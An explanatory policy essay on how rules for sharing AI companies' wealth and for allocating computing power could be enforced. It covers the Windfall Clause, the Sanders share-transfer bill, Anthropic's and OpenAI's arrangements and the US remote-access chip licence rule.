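# Enforcing rules on sharing AI wealth and allocating computing power

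## What the rules require and what it takes to enforce them

A few companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some have become extremely valuable. Investors valued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, at close to $1 trillion in 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Politicians, researchers and several of the companies have proposed giving the public part of this wealth. Their proposals concern windfalls, meaning profits or company values so large that, in their view, there is a special duty to share them. Governments have also begun to decide who may use how much compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

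Rules on sharing AI wealth and rules on allocating computing power raise the same enforcement problem. A company would gain by breaking the rules, and it usually holds the records that would show whether it complied.

### Two families of rules

A sharing rule is a binding duty to give part of AI profits, revenue or shares to the public or a named group. For example, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders published in June 2026, would require companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts to give half of their shares to a public fund.

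How easily a company can avoid a charge depends partly on whether the charge is based on profit, revenue or shares. A company can shrink its profit by adding costs or by reporting income in a foreign subsidiary. Revenue leaves less room for that, but a charge on revenue also hits companies that lose money. A duty to hand over shares requires no profit figure, but the shares bring in no cash until the company pays dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, as Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Share prices also swing. The US government put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel in August 2025. By Mint's count in *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, that holding rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to roughly $41 billion.

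An allocation rule governs who may hold or use compute, and how much. It may cap the amount one user can have, divide a total into quotas, give some buyers priority for chips, or require a data-centre operator to reserve part of its capacity for users such as universities. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

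Some allocation rules restrict people's access to compute, and others provide it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists compute among the things rich countries could share with poorer ones, along with access to AI systems and part of the financial proceeds. It also notes that export controls mostly limit the spread of chips. The type of rule affects who notices a breach. If an operator fails to provide reserved capacity, the university that was supposed to use it knows at once and has a strong reason to complain. If a company exceeds a cap, its supplier and landlord earn money from the excess, and outsiders may not see it.

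### The steps of enforcement

Whatever a rule covers, a working enforcement scheme needs six things:

1. A duty with a trigger, which is the measurable event that brings the duty into force. "Pay a tenth of your profit" is a duty, and "in any year when profit exceeds $50 billion" is its trigger.
2. A measure, meaning an agreed way to count the profit, the shares or the chips.
3. A check on the declaration. The company reports a figure, and someone compares it with evidence that the company does not fully control. This is verification.
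4. A finding of breach by a court, an arbitrator or an agency with the power to decide.
5. A penalty that leaves the company worse off than compliance would have.
6. Someone entitled to demand performance, who may be a public authority, the other party to a contract, or the people who are supposed to benefit.

A gap at one step can undo the others. An excellent audit achieves little if nobody may act on its result.

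Anthropic's recent pledge is a useful test because it contains a duty of sorts and little else. On 18 October 2026 the company said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval. The board could choose to add a further 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has yet to announce, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

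Suppose the baseline turns out to be $1 trillion and the company's value reaches $3 trillion. If each step is half of the baseline, the value has risen by four steps and the fund could receive another 8 per cent. If each step is a 50 per cent rise on the step before, the thresholds are $1.5 trillion, $2.25 trillion and $3.375 trillion, so the company has passed only two and the extra share is 4 per cent. The difference of about $120 billion depends entirely on wording. Even with a precise formula, the board would still control the transfer, so the announcement gives no outsider a right to demand the extra shares. The fund would be a limited-liability company inside Anthropic, and experts told Boston 25 News that such companies face weaker transparency duties than charitable foundations. Anthropic has promised more detail on governance, which may fill some of these gaps.

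The American chip rule, issued by the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), comes closer to a complete scheme. A supplier must obtain a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is roughly the combined power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

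The measure adds up capacity at a single data centre or across "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads. Under that wording, a Chinese company that rented 8 million units from each of two unconnected data centres would appear to stay below the threshold.

Suppliers do much of the checking themselves. BIS expects them to obtain and keep records of how data centres vet their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. The law firm Katten goes further in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), saying that the supplier is then treated as knowing of a prohibited use. On either reading, withholding information no longer protects the data centre or its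 supplier, which is sensible because the company being checked holds the records.

The table compares the chip rule with two proposals and an invented example of a reserve. One of the proposals is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits it later makes. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the recipient of this money as a "Distributor" that would find and fund projects for human welfare.

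| Rule | Status | Who owes | Who is owed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Proposal | A company that signs | The Distributor, on behalf of the public | Whoever the contract names |
| Transfer of half the shares (Sanders bill) | Proposal | AI companies above the receipts threshold | A public fund, on behalf of US residents | The Treasury |
| US licence rule for remote compute | In force | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | The US government | Suppliers first, then BIS |
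| Reserved capacity for universities | Invented example | Data-centre operators | The universities | A licensing authority |

Only the universities in the last row would receive something directly from the company that owes it. Under the two sharing proposals, the company would pay an intermediary, which would pass the money on to the public. A citizen who receives nothing would therefore have to work out whether the company or the intermediary had failed to pay.

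Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that, under international agreements on genetic resources, poorer countries have usually failed to obtain the products of research on the material they supplied. They see unequal power between states as the root cause. If they are right, naming the beneficiary clearly is necessary but will not be enough.

### When evasion pays

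A simple calculation from the economics of law enforcement shows how the check and the penalty depend on each other. Let D be the value of the duty, which is what the company saves by not complying. Let p be the probability that the authorities catch it, and let F be the fine it then pays on top of the unpaid duty.

A company that complies loses D for certain. A company that evades loses nothing if it escapes, and loses D + F if the authorities catch it. Its average loss is therefore p(D + F), and evasion pays when

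D > p(D + F).

If a duty is worth $1 billion, the chance of detection is one in four and the fine is $1 billion, an evader loses an average of 0.25 × ($1 billion + $1 billion), or $500 million. Complying costs $1 billion, so evasion pays. To remove the gain, the fine must be at least D(1 − p)/p, where D is the duty and p is the chance of detection. In this example, that is $3 billion. The fine would have to equal the duty if the chance of detection were one in two, and be nine times the duty if it were one in ten.

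"Catching" a company means noticing the breach, proving it and collecting the money. If the authority notices 80 per cent of breaches, proves 60 per cent of those and collects in half of the proven cases, then p is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. Evasion can therefore be profitable even when a regulator watches very closely.

Rules on allocating computing power need larger fines than rules on sharing wealth, because a company that has used too much compute cannot give the computing time back as it could pay arrears. It risks only the fine, so evasion pays when D > pF, and the fine in the example must rise from $3 billion to $4 billion. An authority can restore some of the lost deterrence if it has the power to seize the chips or forbid the use of a model trained on them.

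The condition leaves out much that affects a company's decision. Managers may fear prosecution or disgrace more than the sum suggests, while a company that pays its arrears five years late, without interest, has had the use of the money for that time. The condition is therefore best used as a minimum test for a proposed penalty, not as a prediction of what a given company will do.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

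The US chip rule already applies to companies, but it is too new to have a track record. Data centres that were already providing amounts of compute that it restricts have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence, so their deadline falls in February 2027. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced.

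The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recalls that BIS used to advise that export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A data-centre operator could use this history to challenge the rule. BIS (2026) also stated in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government, which is a concern because BIS must enforce the rule.

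Beyond ordinary taxation, the United States has no general rule in force that requires AI companies to share their wealth. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the Sanders bill has virtually no chance of passing Congress and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has separately called for a levy on AI firms to support displaced workers. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and President Trump has spoken of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public.

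The Trump administration has announced 43 deals that give the government shares in private companies, or rights to acquire them. The deals show that the US government is willing to own shares, but they are not sharing rules, because a company can decline one without breaking any rule. Each deal is negotiated individually, often with loans or supply agreements attached, and analysts told Mint that many rest on untested legal authority.

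The other development is a series of voluntary pledges. Anthropic has made one, and Elon Musk has promised one share of his company SpaceX to "every kid in America", worth about $10.7 billion in total at the share price at the time, but has given no further details. The agreement on AI controls that technology executives signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. It encourages companies to bring in an independent external auditor, which would provide some checking, but it was billed as "morally binding", according to The National, and companies that break it face no fine.

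### Few companies, and expert ones

Having only a few companies to regulate should raise p in the deterrence condition. An authority that supervises five companies can assign a team to each and examine every declaration, while a tax office with millions of taxpayers has to pick a sample.

Judging a declaration is harder than looking at it, though, because the inspector has to learn from the company's engineers what a group of chips has been doing, and from its accountants why one subsidiary pays another a certain price. An inspector who doubts a restaurant's takings can compare them with those of a hundred other restaurants, but there are too few frontier AI companies for that kind of comparison. The American chip rule deals with the problem by making suppliers question their customers. This draws on commercial knowledge that BIS lacks, but it relies on companies that profit from the sale.

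Hiring experts is also difficult because many of the people who understand these companies have worked for them. The Sanders bill would reserve one of the seven seats on the fund's commission for someone with AI experience, and would bar anyone employed by a covered company in the previous two years. Both provisions are reasonable, but together they leave few candidates.

Punishment is harder still. A $1 billion fine is 0.1 per cent of the value of a $1 trillion company, and a penalty large enough to hurt the company may also hurt the government that imposes it. If a sanction cut Intel's share price by a tenth, the US government's stake would lose about $4 billion on paper. Companies can also respond politically. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the companies' ability to spend money against opponents in elections hinders his talks with AI executives. If a company's managers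 expect the government to back down, they will act as though p were low, however many inspectors there are.

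## Making a company's promise to share profits binding

Companies that would fight a compulsory charge might accept one voluntarily while it still looks unlikely to cost them anything. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes that a company sign a contract, years before it has any windfall, to give away a share of its profits that rises as they grow. The company would sign with a Distributor, which would receive the money on the public's behalf and could sue if the company did not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the idea for discussion and wrote that they were not very confident that companies should adopt it.

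### The trigger and the payment schedule

The promise takes effect when a company's yearly profit before tax exceeds a set share of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Because this threshold rises with the world economy, growth and inflation cannot turn an ordinary large profit into a windfall.

The illustrative schedule works like income-tax bands. Each rate applies only to the part of the profit inside its bracket.

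| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit equals 2 per cent of gross world product would give away nothing from the first 0.1 per cent. It would give a hundredth of the next 0.9 per cent, which is 0.009 per cent of gross world product, and a fifth of the last 1 per cent, which is 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.209 per cent of gross world product, or 10.45 per cent of the company's profit. If gross world product were $120 trillion, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about $251 billion.

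These thresholds are very high. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, above 0.1 per cent, and found none in history that would have reached 1 per cent. A company worth $1 trillion would also owe nothing if it made no profit. A trigger based on market value would cover such a company, and managers would find it hard to lower that value without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

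The 1 per cent bracket raises little money by comparison, but it could help with enforcement. If gross world product were $120 trillion, a company with profits equal to 0.5 per cent of it would owe $4.8 billion. A dispute over that sum would show whether the contract holds before hundreds of billions of dollars depend on it. This test works only if profits rise through the bracket slowly enough for a dispute to reach court.

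### Why directors may sign

Directors have to use the company's money in its interests, so a shareholder could challenge a promise to give much of it away. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware law, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts defer to directors on charitable gifts but expect the gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they have used the federal limit on tax-deductible donations, which is 10 per cent of taxable income. The payment in the example would slightly exceed that limit. If the company's profit reached 10 per cent of gross world product, it would give away about 18 per cent of that profit.

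They answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare it to a grant of stock options. Facebook granted options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. The grant would look absurd if judged by that outcome.

"The Windfall Clause" estimates the clause's cost to a hypothetical company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If the company earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the present cost is given as $649 million. That calculation multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.08 billion, which is still modest for a company with such prospects.

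Directors may sign because a windfall is very unlikely. However, a company that later breaks its promise can cite the same low odds to argue that the Distributor has lost almost nothing.

A company's promise to share profits would probably be binding in the United States. If the Distributor gives something in return, such as publicity for the promise, the promise is an ordinary contract. If it gives nothing, the Distributor can still rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts enforce a promise because someone could be expected to act on it. Courts in California and New York ask for evidence that someone did act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues think the work of setting up a Distributor would provide that evidence.

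### The remedies problem in English law

The value of a binding contract depends on what a court will order if the company breaks it. In *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, Bridge planned to examine this in seven jurisdictions, beginning with England. The English instalment, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, concludes that valuable remedies are not available and that drafters cannot easily fix this. Bridge was a law student, recommended that an experienced barrister check the analysis, and shelved the project in 2023. The conclusion is therefore best treated as a list of problems for practising lawyers rather than as settled law.

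Whether ordinary damages are enough depends largely on when the company breaches its promise. If it reports a windfall and then refuses to pay, the schedule fixes the sum and the accounts prove it. Bridge and a reader who commented on the project agreed that ordinary damages should work in that case. Damages are harder to set if the company breaches earlier, for instance by selling the technology before it has earned anything, because the Distributor must then estimate profits that do not yet exist.

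English courts award damages to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed. They count only losses that both sides knew, when they signed, were "not unlikely" to result from a breach. If the loss depends on future events, the judge estimates the chances of those events and disregards speculative ones. The Distributor would have to persuade a judge that one company was about to earn more than 1 per cent of the world's output, and that company would hold most of the evidence.

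Suppose the promised payments would be worth $100 billion if a windfall came, and the company's own engineers put the chance of one at 80 per cent. The expected cost of keeping the promise is then $80 billion. If the company breaks the promise and the judge puts the chance of a windfall at 5 per cent, the Distributor would win only $5 billion. If the Distributor has an even chance of winning the case, the company's expected cost of breaking the promise is $2.5 billion plus legal costs.

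The Distributor would do better with specific performance, which is a court order to do what the contract requires. English judges have discretion over this remedy, and three limits on it matter here:

- They refuse it when damages would be adequate, and they may think that damages are adequate for a promise to pay money.
- They refuse it to a party that gave nothing in return for the promise, even if the company signed a formal deed.
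- They will not force a company to break a contract with a third party that dealt in good faith.

The third limit leaves the largest gap in enforcement. A company can transfer rights in an AI system almost instantly, so the Distributor may learn of a sale too late to stop it. If the buyer acted honestly, the Distributor can claim only damages, which are difficult to prove.

O'Keefe and colleagues expected that shareholders would lose from a sale of the technology unless the buyer offered at least what it was worth to the company, because the price would count as profit under the clause. This reasoning holds for a cash sale at a fair price, but the reader who commented on Bridge's project described a sale to which it does not apply. A shareholder believes that one business unit has a 30 per cent chance of producing a windfall, and few others know this. The company sells the unit to a second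 company, which has signed no such clause, in exchange for shares in that company, and gives those shares to its own shareholders. The same people still profit from the technology, but no large cash price appears in the first company's accounts.

An English court could disregard a sham buyer set up to defeat the contract. It could also reverse a sale the company made for far less than fair value in order to harm its creditors. In either case, the Distributor would need proof of motive or value, which a company that sells early can easily obscure.

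American law gives the Distributor somewhat more help, because courts there read a duty of good faith into business contracts. English courts seldom do so, and have often interpreted even written good-faith duties narrowly. Bridge's analysis of English law therefore also recommends specific prohibitions, such as a ban on transferring rights in AI technology in exchange for shares without giving the Distributor a day's notice. The Distributor could then ask a court to block the transfer, although a day is very little time to understand the deal.

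### When breaking the promise is cheaper

These weak remedies allow efficient breach, which means breaking a contract because the expected damages are less than the cost of keeping it. Contract damages compensate the victim rather than punish the company, so the penalty F in the deterrence condition, D > p(D + F), is little more than legal fees. If the duty costs $80 billion and the fees are $100 million, breach pays unless the Distributor has more than about a 99.9 per cent chance of winning. Even that figure assumes the court would award the full $80 billion.

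Goodwill and fear of the government would lead some companies to keep their promise, but the delay between signing and paying weakens the incentive to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that signing is attractive because a company enjoys the goodwill immediately and pays much later. By then it has already had decades of that benefit, and paying hundreds of billions of dollars would preserve only what remains.

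### The proposed repairs

One fix is for the contract to have a panel of experts in AI, economics and law, rather than a judge, settle any dispute about the chance of a windfall. The panel's decision would bind both sides, and English courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the company would help to choose the panel and would want members who doubt that a windfall is likely. Experts who seem well calibrated when the parties sign may no longer be well calibrated twenty years later. The company would also know more than the panel about its own systems, so it could wait to break the contract until the panel was likely to underestimate the chance of a windfall.

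The parties could instead agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the company could not argue the opposite in court. But a judge might treat this term as a penalty. English courts strike out terms that impose a burden "out of all proportion" to the injured party's legitimate interest, and a term that exposes a company to billions in damages over profits that may never arrive could look like one. Bridge thought the term was more likely than not to fail.

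Giving the company something in return for its promise is cheap and clearly worth doing, because it removes one bar to specific performance. Other bars remain, since the judge may still think damages adequate and an honest buyer may still keep the technology. The parties could also write that specific performance is the main remedy, but English judges guard their discretion over such orders, so the term would work mostly by making the company expect an order that a judge might refuse.

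Payment in shares is more promising, because English courts sometimes order the transfer of shares that a claimant could not buy elsewhere. A special class of share should therefore improve the Distributor's chances of getting such an order. To issue it, some companies would need their shareholders' support to change their constitutions. Google's AI company DeepMind would have less trouble, because its parent, Alphabet, owns all of it.

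The timing of the share issue matters because a company that issues the shares only after a windfall can move the technology out first and leave the Distributor with part of an empty business. If the Distributor holds shares from the start, it receives its portion when the company hands out shares in the buyer, as in the commenter's example. Bridge suggests that a shareholding might also let the Distributor bring a shareholder's claim against unfair treatment. However, the company would then give up something of value on the day it signs, and the low cost of signing was the main reason to expect companies to agree.

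None of these repairs would help much against a company powerful enough to ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the Distributor's lawyers, and giving the Distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. In an earlier conference paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that the clause alone probably cannot solve the problem of companies deliberately flouting it.

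### When companies would gain by joining

When breach is so tempting, it helps if companies benefit from the clause and want it to survive. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used a game-theory model to work out when they would. In the model, several companies race to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, and a disaster destroys the value for everybody.

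The model also includes "enmity" (e), which measures how bad a company considers a rival's win. An enmity of 0.5 means the company considers it half as bad as a disaster. If the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A smaller lead or stronger enmity therefore makes the race more dangerous.

Under the clause, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Companies value donations less than profit, by an amount called donation enmity, d. Losing is less bad for a company when part of the prize goes to causes it also values to some degree. Effective enmity therefore falls to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd), and the leader can be more cautious.

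In one example, enmity (e) is 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.2, the pledge covers half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4. Without the clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With the clause, effective enmity is 0.3125, safety rises to 0.64 and the chance of disaster falls to 36 per cent. The leader values the prize at only 0.8 after donating, but its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.8 × 0.64, or about 0.51, and the losers also gain.

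Bova and colleagues find such gains under a wide range of conditions, and the gains generally grow as the race becomes more dangerous. In their basic case, where two companies do not yet know who is ahead, joining is worthwhile even if they pledge the whole prize, as long as donation enmity is at most about 0.4. A company so far ahead that it would already choose full safety has nothing to gain from joining. This exception is serious because such a company may be the one most likely to earn the windfall.

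The result also depends on strong assumptions. There is one winner, windfall profits always come with a risk of disaster, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, and the winner pays. The last assumption matters most for enforcement. Bova and colleagues test the clause's credibility by checking whether companies would want to leave it after learning who is ahead, and find that they rarely would. They recognise the larger worry that a winner might refuse to pay, but do not model it. In the example, a winner that has avoided disaster keeps a prize worth 0.8 if it pays and 1 if it does not. If its rivals expect it to default, the clause no longer makes the race less intense and the gain in safety disappears. The model therefore gives companies a reason to want an enforceable clause, but does not show how to make it enforceable.

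### Rivals, investors and competition law

Requiring every company to sign also removes a practical objection. If only some companies sign, investors may prefer the others, which can offer higher returns because they owe nothing. The more public-spirited companies would then be short of capital. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a company pay the Distributor in shares and be allowed to sell new investors preferred shares, which have first claim on windfall profits.

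This protects new investors by moving the cost to the Distributor and the existing shareholders. The more preferred shares the company sells, the less is left for the public, and a company trying to avoid sharing its profits could sell them on generous terms to investors it favours. Limiting these shares would help the Distributor but bring back some of the original objection. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the clause may not be worth pursuing if harmful incentives prove unavoidable.

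Getting every competitor to sign creates a different risk. According to Bridge's analysis of English law, the UK competition authority might regard widespread and well-publicised adoption as coordination between rivals. The agreements would then be void, so the companies could stop paying, and they could face fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Bridge considered this unlikely, and noted that Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua had reached slightly different conclusions in their paper on competition law. Still, Bridge's advice that signatories should not encourage others to join is hard to reconcile with a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has joined. Companies planning such a clause should first ask the authority for its view, as Bridge also recommends.

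### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI limited its own profits, although it never signed a Windfall Clause. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a "capped-profit" company to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues write that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, so an investment of $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

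In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all investors together had a cap of $100 billion before the exchange. If OpenAI produced $120 billion, the nonprofit would receive $20 billion under the cap and about $31 billion with a 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI produced $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion with the stake. The two arrangements break even at about $135 billion. This comparison leaves out the right to extra shares and the different caps for later investors, but it shows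 that the nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI does moderately well and gives up most of the money in the extreme case for which the cap existed.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years, sued over its turn towards profit. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so they did not rule on the allegations themselves (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026)). Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that he would struggle because timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its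 answer (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

The case therefore leaves open whether a donor can hold an AI company to its founding promise. It also shows how easily the deadline for suing can pass when a company changes gradually. The Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits* reports that OpenAI argued for limits of three years on the charitable-trust claim and two on unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had come earlier. A Windfall Clause could reduce this risk by requiring the company to certify every year that it has not moved the technology or changed the formula. If a certificate were false, the Distributor could sue over a breach with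 a clear date.

Few parties had reason to defend the original cap. Investors stood to gain from its removal. The nonprofit had the most direct interest in keeping it, but its own board agreed to the change. That left the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because state attorneys general supervise charities. After OpenAI gave them undertakings, including one that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security, they did not oppose the recapitalisation.

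The two attorneys general are now the main outside enforcers of the new terms. The foundation can act from inside by replacing the company's directors, if its own board is willing to confront a company whose shares make up most of the foundation's wealth. A member of the public who believes OpenAI has broken a commitment can complain to either attorney general, but can't sue for breach of contract because they have no contract with OpenAI.

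## Compulsory sharing through taxes, share transfers and licence conditions

A statute avoids several weaknesses of the Windfall Clause. It binds companies whether or not they agree, the penalty can exceed the sum owed, and an authority with its own investigators collects the payment. A government can require cash, shares in the company, or a payment in return for a permit the company wants. These routes differ in what officials must prove and in what they can take from a company that refuses.

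| Route | What officials must prove | What they can take | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax in money | The company's profit or revenue | Cash and other assets | Report less profit, or report it abroad |
| Tax in shares | That the tax covers the company, and how many shares it has | New shares, with their votes and future dividends | Dispute coverage, or move value into a business outside the tax |
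| Payment for a permit | That the company acted without paying | Nothing directly, but they can withhold the permit | Challenge the legal power, or give up the activity |

A cash tax gives the state the strongest power of seizure, because a tax authority can take money from a bank account. But officials have to work out the company's profit every year. With a permit, the company has to apply and pay before it can act, but this works only while the company still wants the permit.

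Bearer-Friend and Polcz make the academic case for shares in *Sharing the Algorithm*, which proposes that companies owning generative AI pay a one-time tax in equity. Technology companies often lose money for years before they dominate a market, so they start paying income tax late, but their shares have value from the start. They also argue that a tax on equity can reach tax-exempt organisations and can more easily reach a company's activities around the world. This global reach matters most for enforcement, because a share in a parent company is a claim on all its subsidiaries, so moving profit from California to Ireland does not reduce what the public owns.

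The idea has some precedents. American governments already accept some taxes in property, and scholars of wealth taxes, including Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, have considered payment in kind. In 2025 a US judge approved a settlement that gave people harmed by the facial-recognition company Clearview AI a 23 per cent stake in it. The settlement shows that a company can pay in shares, but because Clearview agreed to it, it doesn't show that a government can force a company to do so.

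### Who would owe shares under the Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is a 38-page bill that would put the idea into law. The U.S. Senate recorded it as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. Sanders had no official cosponsors at that point, according to Fortune (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, so it is mainly of interest as a design.

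The bill's $200 million threshold applies to a corporation's or partnership's calendar-year gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The Treasury would adjust that figure every year as training methods improve.

Officials would therefore have to prove receipts rather than profit. The bill also counts companies under common control together, so a group could not split itself into pieces that each earn $190 million.

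Deciding which receipts count is harder. Networking equipment counts as AI computing infrastructure if it "will be used" in an AI data centre, so its maker could owe half of its shares because of how customers use the product. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of potential "AI companies" first among the bill's practical problems. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, also predicts that the tax would reach beyond the leading firms. Every company near the boundary would have a reason to challenge its classification in court.

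The threshold also creates a cliff. A company with $199 million in AI receipts owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half its stock. If investors value that company at $4 billion, the last $2 million of sales costs its owners $2 billion, so managers would have a strong incentive to delay invoices until the next year. A rate that rose gradually, as in the Windfall Clause, would remove most of this incentive.

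To check what sellers declare, the bill would require any business that spends more than a set amount on AI in a year, currently a little over $30 million, to tell the Treasury how much it bought and from whom. This is a good check because the seller does not control the evidence. It works best for chip makers and cloud providers with a few giant customers. A company that sold $20 monthly subscriptions to two million consumers would take in $480 million a year, but no customer would file a report.

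### How the Treasury would get its half

The company would pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury held 50 per cent of the total. If the company has E shares and the Treasury must end up with a fraction r, the number of new shares is

N = E × r / (1 − r).

A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the 200 million total. To give the Treasury 60 per cent, the company would have to issue 150 million, for a total of 250 million.

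The bill includes provisions against several ways of avoiding the share transfer. The Treasury would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders could not keep the voting shares and hand over the rest. The duty to issue shares would override any limit in the company's charter. Buying back shares beforehand would not reduce the number owed, because the bill still counts them. If a company with 100 million shares bought back 20 million, it would still have to issue 100 million to the Treasury, which would then hold about 56 per cent of the resulting 180 million.

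The bill has no matching rule for dividends. The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, and in that time a company could pay its spare cash to its existing shareholders, reducing the value of the half it would then hand over.

Payment also depends on the company issuing new shares. If the board refuses, a tax collector has no shares to seize, and the bill does not allow payment in existing shares. A court could order the board to issue the new shares, but it would be simpler to add a sentence to the bill that treats those shares as issued on the due date.

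The Treasury would keep its half, because the company would have to match any later share issue with an equal issue to the Treasury. If the company gave 10 million new shares to employees, it would issue another 10 million to the Treasury, which would then hold 110 million of 220 million shares.

This protection makes raising money expensive. Suppose the company is worth $200 billion after the first transfer and a new investor puts in $10 billion. To give the investor shares worth $10 billion, the company must issue about 10.5 million shares to the investor and the same number to the Treasury. The company is now worth $210 billion, so the Treasury's half has risen from $100 billion to $105 billion. The old shareholders' stake has fallen from $100 billion to $95 billion.

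Companies would therefore prefer to borrow, since the tax does not apply to debt. They could issue notes whose interest rises with profit, which would pay investors much as shares do. Tax officials can sometimes treat such notes as equity, but they would have to win that argument case by case.

### Splitting companies and keeping them in the country

Several large AI developers also have other businesses. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, would make each of them separate its AI business within 90 days. The AI company could have no other line of business, and it could not lend to non-AI companies, own stock in them or share directors with them. No company with other businesses could own it either, so Alphabet could not keep Google's AI work in a subsidiary.

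The tax falls due on the day of separation or at the deadline, whichever comes first, so delaying the separation would not postpone it past the deadline. But the bill imposes the tax on the separated company and does not say who owes it if no such company exists by the deadline.

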